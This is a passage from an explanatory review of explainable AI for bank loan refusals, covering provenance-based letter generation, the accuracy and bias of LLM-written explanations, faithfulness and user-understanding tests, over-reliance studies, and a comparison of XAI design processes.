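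To answer a request, the service runs a query that starts at the decision and follows the links back to everything the decision derived from. One of the published queries collects all the credit records along the way. The matching explanation plan gives the grammatical structure of a sentence that begins "Your credit score was impacted by" and then lists what the query returned. An open-source language generator fills in the grammar. The result might name the applicant's salary and a late payment, each with a record number that can link to more detail. For bank staff, the dictionary changes "your" to "their".

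The method is also limited because the provenance record shows only that the score used her salary, not whether the salary raised the score, lowered it or made no difference. Huynh and colleagues deliberately do not cover the model's inner workings, and suggest adding LIME or SHAP results to the record. The bank would have to do this, or log the contributions from its additive model, before it could state the main reasons for a refusal.

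If a regulator asks for a new kind of explanation, the engineers can add a query and a plan without changing the lending software, because the service runs separately from it. This works only if the log already holds the necessary facts.

### What it took to build

Huynh and colleagues tried the technical phase on two scenarios that they had developed with a credit rating agency and a local education authority:

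| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance queries | 11 | 4 |
| Explanation plans | 22 | 11 |
| Development time in person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Development time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The engineers did the credit card scenario first, while they were still building parts of the Explanation Assistant, so that scenario's total includes some of that work. The school scenario is therefore a better guide to what a further project would take. For the school scenario, the service needed no further development, and the engineers reused its two audience profiles, mainly changing "borrower" to "guardian" and "the bank" to "the school". Within each scenario, several sentences could share one query.

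The paper calls two hours per sentence an upper bound because the engineers had no visual tools, but the figure may well be too low for another organisation. The three engineers co-wrote the paper and knew the method intimately. They estimated the time afterwards from the first and last entries in the project's edit history and the share of their week each had spent on it. The figure also excludes the legal expert's analysis, the validation and the work of connecting the service to real decision-making software, since the team used simulated applications. In an old bank with several lending systems, connecting the service could easily take longer than writing the sentences.

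According to the edit history, the engineers had to revise an earlier product 13 times, in some cases because a sentence needed a fact that the provenance patterns didn't capture. They were working with a simulation, so they could change the pattern and run the simulation again. A bank that discovered such a gap after a year of lending couldn't include the missing fact in its explanations of that year's decisions, so it should draft the sentences before it starts logging.

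### Letting a language model write the text

Huynh and colleagues chose fixed sentence structures, which took two hours per sentence, even though a language model can write a whole letter in seconds. They worried that generated text could be biased or false. Researchers have since tested both concerns.

Generated text can improve explanations, but it may not help readers make better decisions. In *NEURON* (2026), a study of a clinical system, narratives from a language model scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for the raw SHAP output. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), well-written narratives raised readers' confidence without improving their accuracy, although the readers were language models rather than people.

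Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the four factors that most affected a loan applicant's predicted risk of default, and instructed it to translate them into prose without adding inferences. The applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income for a business venture, and the predicted risk was 94 per cent. The resulting explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate, and left out the size of the loan, which had raised it most. A single case with a weak model can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a strict prompt does not guarantee an accurate explanation.

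In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), five language models each explained 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, using the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table gives the share of those features whose direction the text got right, meaning whether the feature counted for or against the person.

| Language model | All four datasets | German Credit |
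|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 per cent | 92.7 per cent |
| Mistral Large | 89.7 per cent | 81.0 per cent |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2 per cent | 67.8 per cent |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2 per cent | 60.5 per cent |

Most of the errors were "plausible falsehoods", statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. For example, having no checking account counted in favour of applicants in the German Credit model, but it sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini always described it as one. Even with 98 per cent of directions correct, a hundred letters giving three reasons each would contain about six wrong directions. More recent models will probably do better, but a bank that sends 10,000 refusals a year would need a very low error rate.

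There is also some evidence for the worry about bias. On a dataset of Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. The gap came from work experience rather than a reaction to sex. The model misread one to five years of experience as a disadvantage, and more women than men had that much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did react to the demographic label itself when rejecting law school applicants. For 38 per cent of non-white applicants but only 12 per cent of white ones, it added a statement that race and gender had played no role, which left less room to explain the decision within the 250-word limit. Only the two most accurate models, with such attributes withheld from the prompt, showed no significant differences between groups.

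Checking the text after generation helps a good deal. Pratama and Tseng propose checking automatically that every factor in the text was among those supplied, that its direction is right, and that the most important factor appears. If a text fails, the system uses a fixed template. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) have the text revised instead. One component extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, simple rules compare these with the SHAP values, and the writing model revises the text to correct any mistakes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The researchers had deliberately started from the worst of four batches, which left more room for improvement. Adding a component to make the prose smoother made the order of the features less accurate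 on four of the five datasets.

A true but useless letter can still pass these checks. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States with savings over the limit and a home of its own. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. A language model's explanation mentioned only the savings, so a family that followed it would reduce its savings, reapply and be refused again.

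Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, and counted an explanation as valid if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. The five frontier models gave valid explanations in 92 to 99 per cent of the cases sampled for having several reasons, but in only 84 per cent on average when four or more reasons applied independently. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the rate for all 14 open models that had scored below 90 per cent. On three small models, asking what the person should change made almost no difference. The measure is generous, because the advice as written reversed the decision less often. The bank would have the same problem if an applicant exceeded its limits for both default and fraud and the letter explained only the default limit.

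Huynh and colleagues' decision therefore still makes sense for writing the reasons in a refusal letter, although the gap has narrowed. The bank has only a few dozen features, so it needs a few dozen sentences, and staff can check each one before any applicant sees it. A language model could draft those sentences. It could also answer follow-up questions, with the logged facts in its prompt and a check on its output. The bank would have to weigh privacy against accuracy, because the more accurate models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study generally run on an outside company's servers, and the small ones a bank could host itself made the most mistakes.

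### One refusal, from log entry to letter

The figures below are illustrative. When the bank refuses the applicant, its lending software logs these facts, along with each term's contribution to her score:

| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,600 euros | Application form |
| Time in current job | 5 months | Application form |
| Monthly debt payments | 1,066 euros | Credit agency's report of 3 March |
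| Missed payments | None | Credit agency's report of 3 March |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 41 per cent | Bank's calculation |
| Risk of default | 13.9 per cent | Loan model, version 3.2 |
| Risk of fraud | 3 per cent | Fraud model, version 1.4 |
| Decision | Refuse | Limits of 10 per cent for default and 20 for fraud |

A query starts at the refusal and works backwards. The risk of fraud is well below its limit, so only the loan model matters. To find the main reasons as the bank has defined them, the software replaces her inputs one at a time with the typical values of approved applicants:

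| Input | Her value | Typical value | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 41 per cent | 25 per cent | 7.0 per cent |
| Time in current job | 5 months | 4 years | 8.9 per cent |
| Monthly income | 2,600 euros | 3,100 euros | 12.2 per cent |
| Missed payments | None | None | 13.9 per cent |

The bank leaves out anything that would lower the estimate by less than two percentage points, so income drops out and two reasons remain. For each, the software picks the sentence that staff have approved, fills in her value and adds where the figure came from. The glossary replaces "debt-to-income ratio" with everyday words. The finished letter reads:

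> We are sorry that we cannot offer you the loan you applied for. An automated system estimated the risk that you would not repay it, and the estimate was above our limit. The main reasons were:
>
> - You spend 41 per cent of your monthly income on debt payments, which is more than is typical for applicants we approve.
> - You have been in your current job for 5 months, which is less than is typical for applicants we approve.
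>
> If either figure had been typical, your estimate would have been within our limit.
>
> A credit agency told us on 3 March that your debt payments are 1,066 euros a month. If this is wrong, you can ask the agency to correct it and then contact us. We took your income and your time in your job from your application form. If you have questions or would like us to review the decision, you can call our loan team.

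The letter gives no exact limits because of the compromise over gaming. It includes the sentence about typical figures only because the software has run both changes through the model. If she had needed to make both improvements together, the letter would have had to state that.

Before the bank sends the letter, a program checks every value and direction in it against the log. The bank then stores the letter with the log entry. If the applicant calls, the loan officer sees the same two reasons, worded for staff, along with the estimate, the limit and the contribution of each term.

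## Testing whether the explanations are true and useful

The bank now has a letter that names two reasons for a refusal. In the sixth and last stage of the process, evaluation, the team finds out whether such letters meet the design goals. For each goal, Gomes and colleagues ask the team to decide what data to collect, how to collect them and how to turn them into a number. They suggest five strategies:

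- give users a questionnaire;
- ask users to describe in their own words how the system works;
- log figures such as response times automatically;
- give different versions of an explanation to different groups;
- try out inputs for which the team knows what the explanation should be.

After testing, the team tries another extraction technique if the explanations misrepresent the model. If they take too long to produce, the team looks for the slowest component and may have to accept a simpler explanation. It can also add a goal or drop one that turns out not to matter. Some of this testing can happen much earlier, since the team can time an extraction technique as soon as it runs.

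An explanation can pass one test and fail another, so the team should test separately whether it is faithful, whether the addressee understands it and whether it improves what they do. A letter that names the wrong reason may be clear, but it is unfaithful. A printout of every curve in the model would be faithful, but few applicants could follow it. An applicant who understands that her debts counted against her may still not notice that the credit agency has the wrong figure for them.

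### Testing faithfulness

People can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they don't know what the model computed. *RISE* (2018) makes this argument and proposes two automatic tests for explanations of image classifiers. The deletion test replaces parts of the input with a neutral value, starting with the part the explanation ranks as most important. If the ranking is right, the predicted probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the real parts in the same order. Again, if the ranking is right, the probability should rise quickly.

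The bank can adapt both tests to its refused applicant by using the typical values of approved applicants as the neutral ones. Suppose explanation A ranks her inputs as debt ratio, time in job, income, and explanation B ranks them the other way round. The illustrative loan model then gives these estimates, in per cent:

| Inputs changed so far | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
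|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 13.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| One | 7.0 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Two | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.1 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| **Average height of the curve** | **6.9** | **9.6** | **9.6** | **6.9** |

A good explanation has a low deletion curve and a high insertion curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores an explanation by subtracting the area under its deletion curve from the area under its insertion curve. A scores +2.7 and B scores −2.7.

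The result depends on the neutral value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed when researchers used a different neutral value. As with LIME and SHAP, the altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. If the estimate then drops, it's unclear whether the cause is the loss of important information or the strangeness of the input. This is less of a problem for loan applications than for photographs with half the image blanked out.

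*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that even a perfect score does not show how the model arrived at its output, because the tests measure only how the output responds along one sequence of changes. The tests also use only the order of the features, so an explanation that kept A's order but attributed 95 per cent of the applicant's risk to her debts would score exactly as well as A.

Other measures exist, but they aren't interchangeable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several, including "comprehensiveness", the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency", the drop when only the top features remain. Another measure is whether the contributions add up to the difference they are meant to explain. Shapley values pass this test automatically, even if they have other faults.

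In a different kind of test, someone predicts what the model will do with new inputs. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor does this twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The first round is essential because some decisions are easy to predict without an explanation. Suppose a tester correctly predicts 70 of 100 decisions on slightly altered loan applications without the explanation, because small changes rarely alter a decision. If she gets 82 right with the explanation, it deserves credit only for the 12 additional correct predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also scores explanations by this improvement.

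The weakness of this test is that the score depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models to predict how other language models would behave, based on those models' own explanations. Training the explaining models to explain themselves better produced explanations that helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones. The new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they misled predictors that did better without them. A faithful explanation can also fail the test because the predictor doesn't understand it.

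The bank can test the explanations from its additive model more simply. It has defined the main reasons as the inputs that would lower the estimate most if they were typical, which is in effect the first step of a deletion test. A correctly produced letter therefore passes that step by definition. Testing can reveal mistakes in the software or the wording, but it can't show whether the bank's definition of a "main reason" is sensible.

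### Testing understanding

Prediction tests also measure understanding when the person predicting belongs to the intended audience. They examine what psychologists call a mental model, a person's own idea of how something works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a prediction test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to find out how faithful an explanation has to be before it helps anyone.

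They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A highlighted region on each graph was meant to show which part the AI had used. For some participants the highlighting matched the true region completely, and for others it overlapped by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

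| Correctness of the explanations | Decisions predicted correctly | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 69.0 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 62.5 per cent | – |
| 70 per cent | 54.4 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 37 per cent |

People who saw the two least accurate kinds of explanation did little better than chance. The comparison between explanations that were 100 and 85 per cent accurate was inconclusive, so the study doesn't show whether small errors matter. Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and many of the rest scored close to chance.

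Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted successfully, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have understood more than they could put into words. But a team that uses only a prediction test may pass readers who would describe the system wrongly, so it is better to ask both kinds of question.

Satisfaction ratings can't replace such tests, as the last column of the table shows. Well over a third of the people with the worst explanations believed they understood an AI whose decisions they could barely predict. Across all groups, ratings correlated only weakly with performance (at most 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match). *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct. If the bank asked applicants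 whether they found the letter helpful, it would learn something about the letter's tone but very little about what they had understood. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) adds that tests of people's mental models are easier to compare between studies than people's opinions are.

Trust is also a poor substitute for testing the explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but more trust is good only if the system deserves it.

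Most papers on explanation methods don't test them with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had carried one out.

The figure is probably too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and a paper can report a user study without mentioning it there in the words the search looked for. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. They reply that the share would be only 7 per cent even if they had missed nine out of ten studies. The figure depends heavily on which papers are counted, but in both surveys a large majority had no such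 test. Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

A loan officer who sees an estimate and the reasons behind it should accept good estimates and question bad ones. Accepting a bad estimate is called over-reliance, and several large experiments found that explanations increase it.

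Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews or answers to law school entrance test questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some people saw the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer were right 88 per cent of the time.

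The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions but raised it by 5 per cent on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious, so participants learned to be suspicious.

Later studies found similar effects. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified species in images. Help from an AI made them more accurate, but explanations led them to copy its answers more often, including the wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately from 61.8 to 63.9 per cent. The share rose only because people followed the AI more often and it was right 75 per cent of the time.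 Participants got no better at telling good advice from bad, and following every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent.

A bank could easily misread a result like this. Suppose its officers review 200 past loans, and the model's recommendation is wrong for 50 of them. These figures are illustrative:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (out of 50) | 20 | 15 |
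| Correct recommendations accepted (out of 150) | 135 | 145 |
| Correct final decisions (out of 200) | 155 | 160 |

The officers make more correct decisions with the reasons, but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. If the bank employs them mainly to catch mistakes, the reasons have made things worse. The bank should therefore report the first two rows separately. It should also separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the recommendation. One way to do this is the staged design in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which shows the prediction and the explanation at different points in the same decision.

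Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make a recommendation easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which an AI suggested the exit from a maze and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation highlighted the route to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it.

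In the experiment on difficulty, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. The highlighted route did not clearly affect over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest ones, where finding the exit unaided took the most effort. In further experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and people relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that many earlier studies used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task unaided.

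This account is convincing for mazes, where a person can follow an explanation to a wall, but a loan officer can't check the reasons for an estimate in the same way. If he reads "5 months in current job", he can check whether the figure is correct, but it doesn't show whether the applicant will default. The reasons are therefore more likely to help him find wrong inputs than wrong predictions, and the bank should place each figure next to the document it came from.

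The accuracy of the explanations matters too. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), an AI helped people answer questions about activities in videos. Its answers improved their performance only when accurate explanations came with them, and inaccurate explanations were worse than none. The effect of explanations also depends on the person. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and not very confident, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among those who do.

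### Meta-analyses of 2025 and 2026

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. The three meta-analyses below express effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the average result improved by half the usual spread between people.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI with explanations, against no AI | +0.52 |
| Haag | AI with explanations, against AI without them | +0.09 |
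| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with generative AI, against people alone | +0.53 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with generative AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 |
| Berger and colleagues | People with AI and explanations but no feedback, against the better of the two alone | −0.31 |
| Berger and colleagues | The same with feedback | +0.30 |

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) addresses the bank's question most directly. Across 27 articles on classification tasks, nearly all the benefit came from the AI's prediction and very little from the explanation. The explanation's effect of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Even this may be an overestimate. Studies with a high risk of bias, for instance from excluding many participants, reported an effect of 0.28, while those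 with a low risk reported 0.05, which could be due to chance. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. This finding is exploratory, and it is consistent with the experiments in which explanations simply made people follow a good AI more often.

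In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the 74 papers behind an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), and noted which experiments told participants the correct answer after each case. Explanations were associated with poor results when participants got no such feedback and with better results when they did. With feedback, people can learn which explanations suggest that the AI is wrong.

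The evidence for this is still thin. The positive figure comes from 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case and still found no overall benefit from explanations. Lending is also a poor setting for learning from feedback, since an officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults and never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. A bank could partly make up for this by training officers on old loans whose outcomes it knows.

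These experiments tested whether explanations help people make decisions with an AI. They don't count against the refusal letter, because the applicant needs to understand a decision the bank has already made. But the bank has to test whether adding reasons to the loan officer's screen improves decisions.

### Is formal evaluation achievable?

Gomes and colleagues distinguish between "personal" explanations, whose quality only the audience can judge, usually in a survey, and "formal" ones, whose quality a team can measure and compare. For formal evaluation they borrow a framework with three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model performs on test data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned, and relevancy is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into a problem. They call formal evaluation "desirable but unachievable"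 because the last two criteria have no agreed measure.

Their reason doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Without an agreed measure, researchers can't easily rank methods across the field, but a team can still choose a measure for its own system. The preprint itself recommends switching techniques if an explanation's fidelity is low, which a team can find out only by measuring it. Teams could already use the deletion and insertion tests, which were five years old when the preprint appeared.

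Later work has produced more measures of descriptive accuracy but no agreement on them. Baer and colleagues note that there is still no standard that applies across settings. In their experiment, raising correctness from 55 to 70 per cent made no meaningful difference to what people understood, which is a reason not to chase small improvements. Relevancy has become easier to measure, because prediction tests with a no-explanation baseline measure how much an audience has learned, but each result holds only for one audience and one task. A universal score for explanations is therefore not available, but the bank only needs to know whether its own letter passes.

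### Acceptance criteria for the refusal letter

An acceptance criterion is a result that a product must achieve before the team releases it. Each question has one criterion, derived from the bank's existing requirements for the letter. The figures are illustrative.

| Question | Criterion | Where the team goes if the letter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | For every refusal in a one-month trial, a separately written program that reruns the logged model must find the same main reasons as the letter. | Stage 3 (extraction) if the log contains the wrong reasons; stage 4 (formulation) if the log is right and the letter is wrong |
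| Do applicants understand it? | At least 40 out of 50 test readers who have never worked in lending must pick the main reasons from a list of eight, and also predict the bank's decision on at least three of four altered applications. | Stage 4 if they misread a term; stage 5 (interface) if they overlook a paragraph; stage 2 (negotiation) if the letter can't be clear without details the bank wants to keep secret |
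| Does it help them act? | Fifty other readers compare a letter with the applicant's loan statements. Of the 25 whose letter contains a wrong debt figure, at least 20 must notice it and know whom to contact. Of the 25 whose letter is correct, at most 3 may report an error. | Stage 5 if they don't notice the figure or the contact details; stage 1 (analysis) if they need something that nobody had listed as a goal |

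The bank should run the faithfulness test first, because it is automatic and cheap, and there is no point in asking 100 people to read letters that give the wrong reasons. The second criterion includes a prediction task because readers could pick the right reasons just by matching words. For example, one altered application might give the applicant a typical income and change nothing else. A reader who has understood the letter should predict another refusal, since income wasn't one of the main reasons.

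A small test gives only a rough estimate. If 40 out of 50 readers succeed, the share of all applicants who would succeed could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. A bank that wants to be confident of reaching 80 per cent needs more readers or a higher pass mark, and it should settle both before seeing any results.

The same goes for comparing a new letter with the old one. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that two extra errors in 20 predictions was the smallest difference worth caring about. They then tested whether there was a difference and whether they could rule out one that large. When they could show neither, they called the result inconclusive. A bank in that position should recruit more readers instead of concluding that the shorter, cheaper letter is just as good.

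Evaluation continues after the launch because Gomes and colleagues expect users' needs to change. The bank has to repeat the faithfulness test whenever it updates the model, and repeat the reader tests whenever the letters start giving new kinds of reasons. It should also record what applicants ask when they call. If most callers ask how soon they can apply again, the letter may have met all three criteria but left out what applicants most wanted to know. The team then has a new goal to take back to the first stage.

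## How the proposed processes compare and how they have fared in practice

The bank has followed the six stages that Gomes and colleagues proposed, while also drawing on other work. At least four other processes overlap with much of this one. They differ most in where they begin and how they handle the choice of model.

### A reference model in three phases

Chazette and colleagues, who wrote the definition that the bank used for its requirements, also built a reference model, a general template that teams can adapt to their projects. It applies to any kind of software and covers requirements analysis, design and evaluation.

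Requirements analysis starts with objectives, the qualities that the explanations should bring about. Any of the 57 qualities in the researchers' catalogue can be an objective, so a bank might begin with legal compliance or customer loyalty, whereas Gomes and colleagues would begin with the audiences. The team then identifies constraints, such as the addressee's knowledge, the time available and the project's budget. Next, it writes an "explainability vision", which states what to explain and which type of explanation to use. For a refusal, a causal explanation would cite a figure in the applicant's file, while a reason explanation would state why the bank's staff set the limit at 10 per cent.

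In the design phase, the team decides whether to build explanations into the system or add them to a finished one, how to extract the information, and how to present it. In the evaluation phase, the team can test the explanations themselves, for instance by checking whether people understand them, or test their effect on another quality, such as how easy the software is to use.

The worked example concerns a maker of self-driving cars that wants passengers to understand the car's choice of route. Its objectives are understandability, because of an upcoming regulation, and a better user experience, for commercial reasons. Time is the main constraint, because a passenger can study the options before departure but may have only seconds before a motorway exit. The team therefore chooses spoken messages, icons and brief texts, and measures how long passengers take to act on an explanation. However,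 the car already runs on a neural network, so the team can only add a module that explains it. The example therefore doesn't cover whether to choose a different model, which is the most important decision for early planning.

### OpenUPExp and MAB-EX

Many companies already have a software process and won't want a second one for explanations. *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems* (Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto, 2026) therefore extends the Open Unified Process (OpenUP), a lightweight method in which teams develop software in repeated rounds. The extended version, OpenUPExp, adds roles, tasks and documents for explainability. The team writes an explainability vision at the start. It then finds out who has which questions, matches the questions to types of explanation and writes down the requirements. OpenUPExp adds no new activities after this step.

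Mancine and colleagues argue that addressing explainability late can affect model selection, the balance between explainability and performance, and the system's architecture. This is a good reason to start early, but none of their activities deals with model selection.

MAB-EX, short for "monitor, analyse, build, explain", is a loop that runs inside a working system. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses whether something needs explaining, builds an explanation from models of itself and its context, and delivers it to the person concerned. *In Terms of Explainability* gives an example of what such a loop could do. A man tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, an app tells him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself.

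The same paper reduced a longer list of requirements, drawn up with MAB-EX in mind, to nine:

- **Producibility:** the system has some means of producing explanations.
- **Understandability:** the explanation helps the target group understand the matter.
- **Presentation:** the target group can follow its form.
- **Content:** the target group can make sense of what it says.
- **Correctness:** it follows from provably correct models of the system and its context.
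- **Goodness:** it is correct and measurably improves understanding.
- **Timing:** the system can give it before, during or after the event.
- **Scope:** it can cover one case or the system as a whole.
- **Modelability:** developers can model the user, the context, the system and the explanation.

Correctness is the most demanding of these. The bank can prove that a high debt-to-income ratio added 0.72 to the applicant's score, since this is arithmetic inside an additive model, but not why people with high debts default. The paper acknowledges that models of a system's surroundings are always idealised, yet it makes provable correctness part of the definition of an explanation. Taken literally, this would exclude most of what LIME produces, because LIME only approximates a model. The requirement is sensible for a refusal letter but too strict for debugging.

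### The five processes side by side

The remaining process in the table is Explainability-by-Design, the method of Huynh and colleagues that produces sentences from provenance records.

| Process | Starting point | Steps | Outputs | Choice of model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-stage proposal | Audiences and their goals | Analysis, negotiation, extraction, formulation, interface, evaluation | Goals with metrics; tested explanations | In stage three, if no model exists yet | Short examples; no trial on a project |
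| Three-phase reference model | Qualities that explanations should support | Requirements analysis, design, evaluation | Requirements, a design strategy, evaluation methods | The design phase settles whether to build explanations in or add them | One imagined example; an extended version guided work on a navigation system |
| Explainability-by-Design | Legal and business requirements with example texts | Expert analysis, engineering, validation | Logs, queries, sentence plans, a working service | Takes the model as given | Two simulated scenarios, with effort in hours |
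| OpenUPExp | A vision within an existing software process | Vision, elicitation, analysis, specification | Roles, tasks, documented requirements | No activity for it | Two specialists rated the vision document |
| MAB-EX | A running system and models of it | Monitor, analyse, build, explain, in a loop | Explanations during operation | Takes the system as given | For the nine requirements, two imagined traffic scenarios |

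There is little evidence on how well any of these processes work. Chazette and colleagues say that nobody has evaluated whether their reference model is correct and realistic. The two specialists who looked at OpenUPExp found it promising in a short questionnaire, but wanted clearer communication and more technical detail. A case study on real systems is due to run until January 2027. It will measure how useful people find the process, how much mental effort it takes and how good the resulting requirements are, but not whether people understand the finished explanations.

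The processes are similar partly because they draw on related earlier work. The reference model builds on six activities that some of the same researchers had already proposed, and OpenUPExp cites the reference model but also has its own vision. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

A team can combine the processes, since they leave different gaps. Explainability-by-Design gives the most concrete instructions for logging and writing but doesn't help a bank choose between an additive model and boosted trees, which the six-stage proposal does. After the launch, the team could use MAB-EX, for instance to detect an estimate close to the limit and show the loan officer the reasons for it before he decides.

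### Repairing the six-stage order

Gomes and colleagues want teams to plan early because the available techniques change as a project advances, but this doesn't fully justify the order of their stages.

The team doesn't ask where the data came from until the third stage, when it also picks a model and a technique. This is too late, because a bank normally collects its data before it trains anything, and by the third stage it may have bought a dataset that nobody can trace.

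Negotiation, however, comes too early for one of its main tasks, balancing transparency against performance. It happens in the second stage, before the team has any models to compare, so the risk department and the complaints team would be arguing about a loss of accuracy that nobody has measured. The preprint partly makes up for this by letting developers weigh models against techniques in the third stage, but by then the team may already have dropped a goal it could have kept.

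The need for a log appears even later, in the fifth stage (interface design). Developers who don't think of it until then may have to rework the underlying system.

Finally, the preprint allows the team to add or drop goals at any time, including after the launch. This flexibility is sensible, since people's questions change. But dropping a goal is always possible, while adding one may not be. These illustrative goals, which the bank might add a year after the launch, differ a good deal in what they need:

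| New goal | What it needs | Past refusals | Future refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the reasons in simpler words | New sentences | Possible | Possible |
| Tell applicants how a longer time in their job would change the result | Another run of the model | Possible if the bank stored the inputs and the model version | Possible |
| Show which transactions suggested an irregular income | A model that uses transactions | Impossible, because the old model never used them | Possible after retraining |
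| State which employee corrected the application form | A log of corrections | Impossible without another record | Possible once logging starts |

A team could repair the sequence by moving some of the work forward:

1. Before collecting data, identify the addressees and write a few sample explanations by hand, with invented figures.
2. For each sample, list the facts and model properties it needs, and the event after which the team could no longer get them.
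3. Start recording at once anything that would otherwise be lost for good.
4. Train a simple model and a black box quickly, try to explain both, and only then negotiate over accuracy.
5. Continue with formulation, interface design and evaluation as in the original.
6. When someone proposes a late goal, check what it needs before promising it to anyone.

The list in the second step is a project's own version of the table of closing options, with dates added. Writing the samples first also draws on Explainability-by-Design, which gives an example text for every requirement. If the bank's sample letter mentioned the credit agency's report, the bank would know on the first day that its lending software has to store the report's date.

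This order requires more work at the start, and some of that work will be wasted if the bank abandons the project. If the bank already has a model and a log, the original order works about as well. Neither order has been tested in a trial.

### What 14 practitioners described

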